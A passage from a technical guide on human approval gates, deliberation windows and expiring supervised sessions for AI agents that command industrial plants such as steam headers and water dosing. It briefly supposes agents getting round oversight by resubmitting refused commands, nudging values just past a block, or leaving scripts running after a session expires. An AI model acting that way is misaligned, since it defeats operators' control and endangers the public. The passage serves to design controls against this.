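The gate also needs to record who asked for the change. An operator who tells the agent to get more steam to the dryer and then approves the resulting command for 8.4 bar has approved their own request. For a two-person command, the gate should require two human approvals, at least one of them from someone who had no part in the request, such as the shift supervisor or a process engineer with authority over the equipment. The two approvers should use different workstations or devices, since an attacker who controls a shared one could supply both approvals. It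 also helps if the second person decides before seeing the first person's answer, because agreeing with a colleague is easier than contradicting one.

Adding a second operator costs the most at night. A single operator can run ALICE's central control system, according to *ALICE upgrades during the LHC Long Shutdown 2* (2023), and many smaller plants also have one person on the night shift. Staffing a second position around the clock, or 168 hours a week, takes 4.2 full-time employees at 40 hours each, or about five once holidays and sickness are included.

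An on-call engineer is cheaper, but may need 15 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the request, and will see less of the process than the operator. The cheapest option, and probably the best for most plants, is to bar the agent from issuing two-person commands at night and leave them for the morning. If a command can't wait until morning, the operator should carry it out under the plant's existing procedures.

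This creates a loophole, because a lone operator can read the agent's refused proposal and type 3.0 mg/L into the control display. The operator must at least find the right controller and enter the number, and the log will show a person as the source of the change, but nobody else has checked it. The plant should either apply the two-person rule to the operator's own non-emergency changes or accept that the rule restrains only the agent.

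### Refusals, edits and shift changes

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists several approval options in agent products: simple allow-or-deny buttons; a choice between approving, editing and rejecting; and approval with comments attached.

Refusing a command should take no more effort than approving it. If operators had to fill in a form to refuse, they could clear the screen faster by approving, so they should instead choose a reason from a short list, such as "wrong value", "wrong equipment", "bad data" or "not now". Mermer and colleagues propose letting operators mark each of the assistant's suggestions as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks would also help engineers find recurring faults.

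The gate should then block the refused command until a person lifts the block. Otherwise, an agent could resubmit 8.4 bar every five minutes until someone approved it. Someone might well do so, since participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in permission prompts, depending on the set-up. The block also has to cover nearby values, or the agent could ask for 8.39 bar instead.

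*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an approval screen with a "modify" button that lets the operator edit a command's details before approving it. This is convenient when the agent has chosen the right action but the wrong value. In a control system, an edited command should count as a new one. If the operator changes 8.4 to 8.2 bar, the gate should cancel the original command, repeat every check and display the new predicted effect before accepting an approval. The operator then has a chance to notice a typing error, such as 2.8 instead of 8.2. The log should record that the operator chose the new value, and if a colleague had already approved 8.4, that approval should lapse.

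A proposed command may still be waiting for approval when the shift changes. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software framework behind the Berkeley assistant, which saves its full state while it waits for approval and can resume later. This is useful for a long experiment, but in a plant the readings behind a proposal may be out of date by the time somebody answers. Du and colleagues, like Das, recommend checking the conditions behind an approval again before execution.

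At handover, the gate should therefore cancel any held command that the incoming operator doesn't open and take over. If the departing operator has given one of two required approvals, that approval should lapse too, unless they stay until the second person decides.

The incoming operator also needs a list of refusals and the reasons for them. Suppose the day operator refuses 8.4 bar because of the temporary heat exchanger. A night operator who doesn't know the reason sees only a slow dryer and a plausible request for more steam. The gate should produce the list automatically, since people may not keep one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that only 20% of the software developers it studied logged or audited their AI agents' actions. The block on 8.4 bar should stay in place through every handover until the fitters have removed the exchanger and someone has closed the permit.

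## Setting the deliberation window

A held command can lapse at a shift change, but most commands need a deadline well before that, because the process keeps changing while the operator reads. The engineers who configure the gate have to choose how long each kind of command may wait, and what the gate does if nobody answers.

### What silence means

If the operator neither approves nor refuses a command in time, the gate cancels it in an *approve-to-run* window and releases it in a *veto-to-stop* window. These are levels 5 and 6, respectively, on Sheridan's scale. This default is the only difference between the two windows, and both may show the operator the same panel, countdown and buttons.

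An operator who doesn't answer may have read the request and had no objection, may be away from the desk, or may be looking at a frozen display, and the gate can't distinguish between these cases.

If the network loses an approval, the command doesn't run and the operator can try again, but if it loses a veto, the command runs even though someone refused it. To get a command through under veto-to-stop, an attacker only has to block the operator's screen until the deliberation window ends, which is probably easier than forging an approval.

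Das's draft rules out veto-to-stop for physical outputs with the rule "Timeout MUST NOT actuate". *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a more general draft, leaves the choice to the designer. It describes questions that an agent can ask a person, with a deadline, a fixed set of answers and a default that applies if the deadline passes. For a control command, the default should nearly always be to change nothing.

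Shahid and colleagues also want the record to distinguish a person who declines to decide from one who never answered. This distinction could be useful in a control room, because an operator who presses "I can't judge this" has at least seen the request, and the gate can pass it to a process engineer while there is still time. Similarly, if a command runs because nobody vetoed it, the log should record it as "released without an answer", not "approved".

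### Commands that could run without an answer

Morrison and Whiteside's scheme requires a person to approve the exact command for state-change commands, such as starting a pump or leaving the operating band, so these can't use veto-to-stop. Adjust commands can use it, but a plant could also release them with no window. Veto-to-stop therefore makes most sense as an extra precaution for commands that the plant already trusts the agent to send.

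For example, an agent might propose lowering the steam header pressure from 8.0 to 7.9 bar at night to save fuel. The engineers have judged every value in the band acceptable, and the operator can restore the pressure in minutes without lasting damage. A five-minute veto window lets the operator stop the change if they are about to start another dryer. If they are away from the desk, the change goes ahead and the plant is no worse off than without a gate.

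Even then, the gate should check throughout the window that an operator is logged in and that the display is responding, and cancel the command if it loses contact.

A plant that needs a reserve valve to open before a tank runs dry should use conventional automation rather than veto-to-stop on an agent's command. If the operator didn't answer, veto-to-stop would open the valve without anyone checking the agent's judgement. It is most tempting for urgent commands like this one, because opening the valve seems better than letting the agent's request lapse.

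### Minimum and maximum holds

A window can have a lower limit as well as an upper one. A *minimum hold* keeps the approve button inactive for a short time so that the operator can't release a command by reflex. After a *maximum hold*, the gate cancels the command because the proposal is too old or the command would come too late.

A minimum hold of 20 seconds would hardly slow a careful reader, since people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically took longer than that with the more detailed screens. The hold mainly prevents accidental clicks and stops operators from habitually approving a panel as soon as it opens. It can't make anyone read, since an operator can wait out the 20 seconds without looking at the panel. The refuse button and the operator's own controls should work immediately.

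Decisions may also need to be slower at the start of an upset. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, assumes that operators are most likely to make errors immediately after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. A gate could cancel all optional proposals when several alarms arrive together, so that the operator has only the upset to deal with.

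The maximum hold depends on what the command is for. The physics of the process sets the deadline for a command that would correct a dangerous deviation, while the deadline for one that would only save fuel depends on how quickly the information behind it goes out of date.

### The time budget for a corrective command

Process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the hazardous event if nothing is done. A corrective command has to take effect within that time, and the operator's decision is only one of the steps. The longest safe window is

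window = process safety time − detection − proposal − execution − process response − margin

Suppose the tank that feeds the pumps at a waterworks is 60% full when its inlet blocks, and the level falls by 2 percentage points a minute. At 20% the pumps start to draw in air and the mains lose pressure, which can let dirty water in through leaks. The process safety time is therefore (60 − 20) ÷ 2 = 20 minutes. An agent detects the falling level and proposes opening a valve from a reserve supply.

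| Minutes after the blockage | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The level falls far enough for the agent to detect the problem | 2 min |
| 2 to 3 | The agent prepares its proposal and the gate checks it | 1 min |
| 3 to 9 | The operator examines the proposal and decides | 6 min |
| 9 to 10 | The gate releases the command and the valve opens | 1 min |
| 10 to 16 | Reserve water arrives and the level stops falling | 6 min |
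| 16 to 20 | Margin for errors in the other figures | 4 min |

The window is 20 − 2 − 1 − 1 − 6 − 4 = 6 minutes. This includes the time the operator needs to notice the request, so someone who returns to the desk after two minutes has four minutes left to decide.

The gate should store the deadline as a clock time, here nine minutes after the blockage. If the agent takes six minutes instead of two to detect the problem, its proposal appears at minute 7 and the operator has only two minutes to decide. A fixed six-minute timer would run until minute 13 and use up the whole margin. For the same reason, an edited or resubmitted command should keep the original deadline.

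The starting point for process safety time can cause confusion. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote a definition from the standard IEC 61511 that counts from the failure, but their own formula counts from the alarm:

process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

If the tank's low-level alarm sounds at 56%, the formula gives 18 minutes, because two of the 20 minutes have already passed. Subtracting detection time again would make the window too short, and counting 20 minutes from the alarm would make it too long.

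The rate of change is often the least certain number. Akintoye and Harrow calculate a first estimate from flow rates and equipment limits, then check it with a simulation, because pressures and temperatures rarely change in a straight line. The deliberation window can be very sensitive to this rate. If the tank loses 3 percentage points a minute instead of 2, it reaches 20% in just over 13 minutes. The other steps and the margin take 14 minutes, so no time remains for a decision. ONR recommends testing whether foreseeable delays could cause sudden failures of this kind, which it calls cliff-edge effects.

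When the six minutes run out, the gate cancels the agent's command and sounds an alert. The operator can still open the reserve valve from the ordinary display. The four-minute margin allows for such late action and for errors in the estimates, so engineers shouldn't use it to give the agent a longer window.

An optional optimisation has no such limit. If the agent proposes lowering the header pressure to save 10 kilograms of gas an hour, a three-hour wait uses an extra 30 kilograms of gas and creates no danger. The operator can leave the request until a quiet part of the shift, as long as the information it is based on is still correct.

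### When an approval goes stale

An operator approves a command based on the process state shown on the screen. If that state changes before the command runs, the approval may no longer make sense, even though its signature is still valid and the command is unchanged.

Suppose the agent proposes 8.4 bar when the header reads 8.0 bar. The engineers have decided that an approval holds only while the measured pressure stays within 0.5 bar of that reading, because a larger change probably means that something else is wrong. Several machines then start up, and the pressure drifts down by 0.2 bar a minute. The approval is good for

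0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 minutes

After that, the gate has to recheck the proposal. It should show the operator the new pressure and a new prediction, and ask for a new approval.

The 2.5 minutes start when the sensor takes the reading, not when the operator presses the button. If the reading is 30 seconds old when the panel opens and the operator takes 90 seconds to approve the command, the gate has 30 seconds left to use the approval. On a SCADA system that polls its devices once a minute, the reading may be a minute old when the operator first sees it.

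A timer alone is not enough, because the drift could speed up. The gate should compare the live pressure with the original reading just before it releases the command, and keep the timer as a backup in case the live reading fails. Das's final check doesn't include this comparison, so a plant would have to add it.

Some changes make a proposal stale at once. A new alarm on the same equipment, a new work permit or a setpoint change by someone else should cancel its approval, however recent. The same applies if a pump stops or a controller goes from automatic to manual.

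Corrective commands need a different test because the process is already moving. The tank in the earlier example is at 54% when the agent's proposal appears and 42% when the window closes. If a 5-point change cancelled the command, it would be cancelled in under three minutes, while it was still needed. The gate should instead check that the level is close to the predicted path. If the level is falling much faster than 2 points a minute, the time budget no longer applies and the gate should alert the operator immediately.

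### How long operators need

The time budget gives the longest safe window, but six minutes may be too short for an operator to make a good decision. For decades, engineers have studied the similar problem of how much time an operator needs to respond to an alarm when the plant's safety depends on that response.

In *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, the process-safety consultant Bridges (2017) sets some of the shortest limits. Bridges wants the allowed response time to be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if they have to work in the plant. The allowed time should normally be no more than half the process safety time. Within the allowed time, the operator must diagnose the problem, make the change and get out of harm's way.

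These limits assume that operators have rehearsed the response. Bridges wants each alarm to have a troubleshooting guide that covers what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Operators should practise until the chance of failing to finish in time is below one in ten, which may require drilling each operator on each alarm once a year. He points out that operators often have no time to consult a procedure when the alarm sounds.

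Akintoye and Harrow use a much longer minimum. They cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems, as recommending at least 20 to 30 minutes for an alarm that counts as a layer of protection. They then simulated three faults on a distillation column in a para-xylene plant: an overheating compressor, rising column pressure and falling liquid level. In all three cases the process safety time was well below that minimum, so they concluded that an alarm would not be effective protection.

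The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 divides the operator's time into diagnosis and action. Lee, Lee and colleagues give figures from its 1994 edition in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (2014). They say that edition drew on simulator measurements. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
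|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 min | 1 + *n* min | 7 min |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 min | 3 + *n* min | 14 min |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 min | 5 + *n* min | 26 min |

Operators get more time for rare events because they are less familiar with them. These figures come from the 1994 edition of the standard, which the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) replaced. The society reaffirmed the 2019 edition in 2024, and designers applying the standard should start from it.

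British nuclear practice is more cautious. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a plant to stay safe without operator action for about 30 minutes after the operator learns that a safety system has to act, and expects automatic systems to handle anything that needs a faster response. It also cites International Atomic Energy Agency guidance that suggests 60 minutes for actions out in the plant. The 30 minutes is a design principle meant to make designers build safety systems large enough to work unaided while the operators think. It is not a measurement of how long people take.

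ONR accepts shorter times in some circumstances. Its example is a crane driver who is already paying attention to the load, gets a clear alarm and only needs to respond by stopping the crane. Short times are easier to justify when the signal is unambiguous, the action is simple, and the operator has no competing tasks and gets clear feedback afterwards.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also considered requiring a minimum time. NRC's *Item B-17* describes an analysis from the early 1980s that assumed trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. The analysts described their uncertainties as very large. The NRC eventually closed the matter without new requirements, partly because training and emergency procedures had improved.

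The six-minute window for the tank satisfies Bridges' limits, since the operator has more than five minutes and the valve is open by minute 10, half the process safety time. It also covers the five minutes of diagnosis that the 1994 nuclear standard allows for common events, but it is much shorter than the other figures. Six minutes is probably enough if operators have rehearsed a blocked inlet and the reserve valve is the usual response, but not if the agent proposes something they have never seen.

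None of these criteria covers an AI agent's proposal. The agent may save time by pointing to the likely cause, but the operator then has to check its explanation as well as the process. Disproving a wrong explanation could take the operator longer than diagnosing the problem alone. Until a plant has timed its own operators, it shouldn't shorten the window on the assumption that the agent has already done the diagnosis. It should also allow extra time if several proposals may be waiting at once.

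The plant also has to consider who will correct a bad approval. Bridges doesn't count an operator as protection against their own error, because the fatigue, distraction or misunderstanding that caused it may still be there. If an operator approves a wrong dose, the plan for reversing it should rely on an automatic check or another person.

### The Oldsmar water plant

An incident at a Florida water plant gives a sense of how much time there can be to deliberate. On 5 February 2021, an operator in Oldsmar saw a jump in the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical the plant uses to control the water's acidity. According to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021), the county sheriff said that an intruder with remote access had raised the setting from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The intruder was in the system for three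 to five minutes, and the operator reversed the change immediately.

FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago* reports that the sheriff said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply. City manager Al Braithwaite said then that acidity alarms would have alerted staff in time even if the operator had missed the change.

The intrusion itself is now in doubt. The FBI said in April 2023 that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, according to Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). Braithwaite, who had left his post, said FBI officials had told him that the employee who caught the change had probably caused it by banging on his keyboard. The FBI did not comment on that account, and the sheriff's office said its case was still open. CyberScoop's *Did someone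 really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that the water industry's information-sharing centre suggested someone may have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left extra zeros at the end.

No AI agent was involved, but the timing is useful whichever account is right. If an agent had noticed the wrong setting and proposed restoring 100 parts per million, the operator could have taken an hour to decide without endangering anyone, because the water would not have reached customers for at least 24 hours. The plant would, however, have had to discard more water. A simple range check would have been better still, because it could have rejected 11,100, which is 111 times the normal value, without human judgement.

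In the earlier chlorine example, by contrast, the waterworks that pumps straight into the mains would have no time for deliberation. A wrong dose reaches the first house in 20 minutes but takes 25 to detect and divert, so even with instant approval the diversion would come five minutes too late.

### When no window is long enough

Engineers can sometimes give the operator more time. Akintoye and Harrow suggest using simulation results to reset alarm limits. An alarm on the tank at 58% would sound a minute earlier than one at 56%, but an alarm too close to the normal level will go off whenever demand rises. Cutting the margin or assuming a faster operator would lengthen the calculated window without giving the operator any more time.

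If the window is still too short, conventional automation is usually the best choice. A level switch can open the reserve valve at 50% using fixed, tested logic, and the agent can suggest to the operator what blocked the inlet. If the consequence is severe enough, the function belongs in the safety instrumented system. The agent's proposals should not count as safety alarms. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm and the operator's response as part of a safety instrumented system if the plant relies on them to reduce a major risk more than tenfold. A language model would be very hard to qualify for that role.

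A *pre-approved response* suits cases that need some choice, such as which of three reserve supplies to use. It works like the permission for an adjust command, but the gate releases the action only if agreed conditions hold. Das describes a permission of this kind that names the area, devices, data points, range of values, operating mode and end time. The gate checks each write against the permission locally, and anything outside it goes back for a full evaluation. For the tank, the permission might let the agent open one of the three valves by up to 50% until Friday, if two level sensors both read below 50%. The gate has to read the sensors itself, because an agent misled by a false log entry might wrongly report a low level.

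Some commands fit neither approach because the right action depends on facts that no sensor records, and a wrong action could be as harmful as a late one. In these cases, the agent should have no control over the equipment and should only alert the operator, who can act without waiting for the gate. This saves the time the agent would spend preparing a command, but the operator still has to diagnose the problem and act. If they can't do that in time either, ONR advises nuclear plants to change their design or the way they run. At the waterworks, that could mean storing treated water for a few hours before it enters the mains.

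## Running supervised sessions that expire

Some jobs consist of many small commands, each chosen after seeing the effect of the last. Approving each command separately constantly interrupts the operator, who still gets little idea of how the job is going. In a supervised session, the operator gives one approval at the start, then watches and can stop the agent. The operator can no longer refuse a bad command before it takes effect, so the session's limits must allow only commands that are tolerable both individually and in any possible sequence.

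### Jobs that suit a session

Loop tuning is well suited to a supervised session. An engineer who tunes the steam header's controller changes *K*ₚ or *K*ᵢ slightly, waits for the pressure to settle and tries again, perhaps 30 times in an afternoon. If an agent did this and an operator spent 35 seconds on each request, roughly the median for the fuller screens in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the approvals would take less than 20 minutes. But a request would arrive every eight minutes, and a panel that shows *K*ₚ going from 10 to 10.5 gives the operator almost nothing to judge. The operator needs to know whether the pressure settles faster or begins to oscillate, and can see that only by watching the trend.

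Commissioning, the work of bringing new equipment into service, has the same pattern, and engineers are usually standing by the equipment anyway. A fault can also call for many small steps. If a filter at a waterworks is clogging, for example, an agent might shift the flow to the other filters a few per cent at a time. Handling a fault is the riskiest use of a session, because the operator may be too busy to watch the agent. If nobody else on shift is free to watch, the agent should go back to proposing commands one at a time.

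Only adjust commands can run on a session's permission alone, because Morrison and Whiteside require a person's approval for each state-change command. A tuning test, for example, often begins by switching the controller from automatic to manual, and the operator has to approve that change separately. Under their draft, approval of one command never becomes a standing permission for others like it.

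### What the operator grants

A person should make the request that begins a session, even if the agent drafted it. Suppose the waterworks has installed a new chlorine dosing pump and suspended the agent's usual permission to adjust the dose until engineers trust the pump. The engineers want the agent to trim the dose for a morning while they compare the analyser's readings with laboratory samples.

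| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Trim the chlorine dose during checks on the new pump |
| Supervisor | The shift operator, by name, with a named deputy |
| Device and action | Write the dose setpoint on one controller |
| Operating band | 1.9 to 2.1 mg/L |
| Largest single change | 0.04 mg/L |
| Rate limit | Six writes an hour, at least ten minutes apart |
| Required state | Controller in automatic and accepting remote commands; no active dosing alarm |
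| Start and end | 09:00 to 11:00 |
| End condition | Dose stays at its last accepted value; agent loses write access |

The supervisor has to be one person who is on shift for the whole session and has the authority to stop it. If the request names "the control room" as the supervisor, everyone there can assume that somebody else is watching.

Das's hot-path envelope, a permission for pre-approved responses, can also serve as the basis for a session. It fixes the zone, devices, range of values, mode and end time. Any write outside these limits goes back for a full evaluation, as does any write made after the version number of the plant's rules or of its revocations has changed. An engineer who edits the rules therefore suspends every envelope that relied on the old ones. Each write still needs a matching hash and a single-use authority.

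At the waterworks, a proposal for 2.15 mg/L would therefore become an ordinary held command outside the session. The supervisor could approve it on the usual panel, but doing so should not widen the band for the next write.

Das designed the envelope so that a 20-millisecond loop would not have to wait for a remote server. The envelope has no supervisor, no rate limit and no limit on total change, so it provides only part of what a supervised session needs.

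In the July version of his draft, Morrison calls the equivalent permission a consent grant. It names the equipment, the type of action and an expiry time, and the person or organisation that issued it can revoke it at will. In the August version, Morrison and Whiteside call it an authorisation grant and distinguish it from consent to read data about a person, which another of Morrison's drafts covers. The newer grant must also include the agent's name, the issuer's signature and a hash, so that the log can show exactly which grant was in force.

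A broad grant gives the agent no extra credit in this scheme. The gate must compare each command with the equipment and action named in the grant, and be able to give a distinct reason for a refusal. The reason helps the supervisor because "expired" means that the job needs a new session, while "wrong equipment" means that the agent tried to go beyond the job. According to Morrison and Whiteside, a format by Schrock meets all their requirements and has separate refusal reasons for these cases.

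The grant doesn't need to include a range of values, so by itself it could allow any dose. A plant can take the range from Das's envelope, and the signature, named agent and revocation from the grant. It has to add its own limits on rate and total change.

### Why small steps need a total limit

In the chlorine session, the agent may make six writes an hour for two hours, each changing the dose by up to 2% of the original 2.0 mg/L. Any one of those steps would be hard to object to. If they all go in the same direction, however, the total change is

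2 hours × 6 writes an hour × 2% = 24%

and the dose ends at 2.48 or 1.52 mg/L. The plant's usual band of 1.8 to 2.2 would stop the agent after five steps, at 10%. The engineers want to stay closer than that while they test the pump, so they add a separate limit of 5% on the total change, which produces the session's band of 1.9 to 2.1. The agent can take two full steps upward and one half step. After that it can only hold the dose or bring it back down, unless the supervisor approves more.

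Like the plant's usual band, both percentages need a fixed reference. If the gateway measured each 2% from the current dose, twelve increases would compound to 1.02¹² − 1, or almost 27%. If it measured a second session's 5% from the dose at which the first ended, the agent could go from 2.0 to 2.1 and then to 2.205, which is outside even the usual band. The gateway should measure both percentages from the last dose that a person chose.

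If the gateway counts writes by the clock hour, the agent could make six just before 10:00 and six just after without exceeding the rate limit. The ten-minute gap between writes prevents this. The analyser at this waterworks also takes ten minutes to show a change, so the supervisor can see the effect of each write before the next one.

A limit on how far the dose can move from its original value doesn't restrict how often it moves. The agent could alternate between 1.98 and 2.02 mg/L all morning. That would do no harm here, but similar movement would cause wear on a large valve, so the engineers might also cap the sum of all movements.

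### Starting, watching and stopping

The supervisor should start the session at their own workstation, after the gateway checks that the controller is in the required mode and the dose is still 2.0. If the supervisor arrives at 09:20, the session starts then and still ends at 11:00.

The live view should show the dose trend with the session's limits drawn on it and each write marked. It should also show the agent's next intended write, the remaining allowance for total change, any refused commands and the time left. These readings have to come from the control system and the gate, because an agent working from a faulty sensor or misled by a false log entry could tell the supervisor that a process is fine when it is going wrong.

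The stop control has to act on the gateway, because an instruction to the agent may arrive too late or have no effect. Pressing it should block new writes and discard waiting ones without shutting down the pump. Its label should make clear that the pump won't shut down, since an operator who fears stopping the plant will hesitate to press it.

One way to build the stop is to have the button raise Das's revocation number, so that every envelope issued under the old number needs a new evaluation. This would interrupt all the plant's sessions unless each had its own number. Das's pseudocode for the final check also doesn't recheck the revocation number, so a write that already had its authority could still go through until that authority expired, which takes five seconds in his sample data. The stop signal should therefore reach the last component that can refuse a write, as well as the software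 that issues authorities.

The gateway also has to use its own clock to enforce the expiry. In an isolated plant that clock can drift, and an attacker who set it back could prolong the session. A countdown that nobody can adjust is a useful second limit, provided restarting the gateway doesn't reset it to two hours.

When the session expires at 11:00, the gateway should delete its keys, close the agent's connection and disable any temporary account without waiting for a person. People are unreliable at this task. NERC's standard CIP-004-6 required utilities to remove a person's remote access within 24 hours of a termination action, such as a dismissal. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, reports in *Enforcement Explained* that it has seen many violations of that rule.

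The supervisor and an engineer should review the session the same day. They need to look at refusals as well as writes, because an agent that tried to set 2.15 mg/L nine times may have misunderstood the job. They should also decide whether to keep the final dose or restore 2.0 mg/L, and their choice becomes the reference for the next session. If the gateway couldn't determine whether a write took effect, somebody has to check the controller before closing the record.

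### Revoking a session when the plant is cut off

People outside the control room may also need to end a session, for example if a company's security team discovers at 09:18 that someone has tampered with the agent. Morrison and Whiteside require that a revocation stop further commands within a time the plant has declared. But a gate in a plant cut off from outside networks relies on stored records and can't act on a revocation it hasn't received. Morrison and Whiteside acknowledge that their draft doesn't fully resolve this conflict.

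If a revocation can't reach the plant, expiry limits the damage because the agent can keep writing only until the gate's stored records become too old or the session ends, whichever comes first.

Suppose the waterworks accepts records up to one hour old and lost its outside connection at 09:15, just after updating them. The gate would keep accepting the agent's writes until 10:15, so the agent could make six more after the security team's revocation. With a 24-hour limit, it could make ten before the session ended at 11:00. In both cases, it would have to stay between 1.9 and 2.1 mg/L. A five-minute limit would stop the agent at 09:20, but even a brief network failure would then interrupt the session.

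The strict setting is better for an optional job like this pump check, which can wait. Under that setting, the gate requires a working connection to the revocation service and suspends the session if the connection fails. A plant isolated by design can't connect to an outside revocation service, so it should keep its own on site. In either plant, the supervisor's stop button should work without an outside connection, and the security team should have the control room's telephone number.

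### What vendor access and permits to work already require

Plants already give outsiders temporary access to their control systems, usually so that equipment suppliers can do maintenance. NERC's standard CIP-005-7 requires utilities to be able to detect and cut off vendors' remote sessions. The rule covers both a technician at a keyboard and a direct connection between two systems, which is closer to an AI agent. It doesn't require anyone to watch the session or set a time for it to end. The rule doesn't apply to an agent that the utility runs itself, because that agent isn't a vendor, but the utility could still use it as a model.

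That version is due for replacement. NERC asked to retire it in its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval*, and the final draft of the successor, NERC's *CIP-005-8* (2024), dates from April 2024. On 19 March 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a package of eleven revised standards, mainly to let utilities use virtual machines in place of physical computers. The approval took effect on 26 May, according to FERC (2026), but utilities have about two years to prepare.

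The standards' exact start date needs checking. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, but also gives the start as the first calendar quarter that is 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would ordinarily be 1 July 2028.

In March 2023, FERC approved CIP-003-9, which extends protections for vendor remote access to "low-impact" systems, those whose failure would affect the grid least. With this change, such protections apply at every bulk electric system facility in the continental United States, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023).

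IEC 62443-4-2 is the part of the industrial security standard that covers individual components. From security level 2, it requires any component that allows remote sessions to be able to end them after a period of inactivity or when an authorised person chooses. An inactivity timer is a poor fit for an agent, because an agent that reads the analyser every minute is never inactive. The gate has to set a fixed end time instead. From level 3, components must also limit the number of simultaneous sessions. This limit is meant to prevent overload, but a plant could use a similar one to stop two agents from working on the same loop, each with its own 5%.

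The wording of the session termination requirement may change in Europe. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment that aligns this part of the standard with the Cyber Resilience Act, would change it. The draft was at the enquiry stage in February 2026. It proposes a three-year period for withdrawing conflicting national standards, so products built to the 2019 text will probably be on sale for some time.

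Permits to work are older than any of these rules and resemble supervised sessions more closely. A responsible person signs a document that lets a named team do a described job on particular equipment until a stated time. When the team finishes, it formally hands the equipment back. A supervised session could end with a similar hand-back, with the supervisor confirming the final dose and the controller's mode before the plant returns to normal operation.

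Das requires the gate to reject a permit for one unit when the agent writes to another, even if both are in the same zone. The gate should also recheck permits during the session. If fitters receive a permit to open the chlorine line at 10:00, or the pump test permit expires, the agent's access should end then.

### Four ways a session can go wrong

The supervisor may stop watching because a telephone call distracts them, or because their attention fades after the agent has made no mistakes for an hour. The gate can require them to confirm every 30 minutes that they are watching, preferably by entering the current dose, since people can press "OK" without looking. The limit is still necessary, because the agent can make three writes between checks and use up its whole 5% allowance.

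If the supervisor doesn't answer within two minutes, the session goes to its safe end condition, a pause. The gate blocks further writes, the controller holds the last accepted dose in automatic, and the control room gets an alert. The supervisor or the deputy can resume the session, but its end time stays the same. Remote water sites have few staff, and Das notes that limits on flow and pressure provide much of the protection there. A site that can't provide a supervisor shouldn't run a session.

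Routine extensions cause a slower failure. The pump check isn't finished at 10:55, so the supervisor clicks "extend", and after a month of this the agent has permanent access that no one decided to give it. To be safe, the session should close at 11:00 whether or not the job is complete. Continuing requires a new request, approved by someone other than the supervisor, that keeps the original reference dose and allows only what remains of the 5%. If the same job needs a session every day, the engineers should decide openly whether to add it to the standing permissions for adjust commands.

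A command can also enter a queue before the session expires and reach the equipment afterwards. Ordinary computer security doesn't always prevent this. CSF Tools' *03.01.11* reproduces a NIST requirement that session termination end a user's processes, except those the user created to continue afterwards. That exception makes sense for an overnight backup, but an agent could use it to leave a script running that adjusts the dose at noon. The session should therefore not allow scheduled tasks or background scripts.

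Das's final check refuses an expired authority, but an authority can outlast the session. If a session ends at 11:00 and the gate issues a five-second authority at 10:59:58, the authority remains valid until 11:00:03, so the gate has to shorten it to end with the session. Some controllers also accept a gradual change, such as a rise to 2.1 mg/L over 20 minutes. If one starts at 10:55, it will continue until 11:15 without further commands. The gate should refuse a change that can't finish before the session ends. A session ends safely when the queue is empty and no change is in progress. If the result of a late write is unknown, a person should check the controller.

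The hardest failure to handle is a session that expires halfway through a procedure, because keeping the last value isn't always safe. Suppose an agent is tuning the pressure loop on a steam header, and the operator has approved switching the loop to manual for a test. If the session expires during the test, the valve stays at its last setting of 54%, and nothing corrects the pressure as machines start and stop. Extending the session automatically would remove the fixed end time that makes it safe to grant.

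Engineers should instead divide the procedure at points where the plant could stay indefinitely, and have the gate check that enough time remains to reach the next one. If a test takes 15 minutes, the agent can't begin one after 10:45. A stop or a network failure can still interrupt a test, so the request has to include a way to return the plant to a safe condition without the agent. For the steam header, that condition is automatic control with the last tuning constants that a person approved. The control system's own tested logic should restore these settings without moving the valve suddenly. If it can't, it should alert the supervisor to take over by hand.

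## Whether operators catch bad commands

Every form of confirmation gate relies on a person noticing that a command is wrong, whether they are reading a panel or watching a trend during a session. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people notice such errors, mostly with automated aids much simpler than today's AI agents. Automation bias, or relying too much on such an aid, can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator approves an agent's bad command.

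### Experiments in simulated process control

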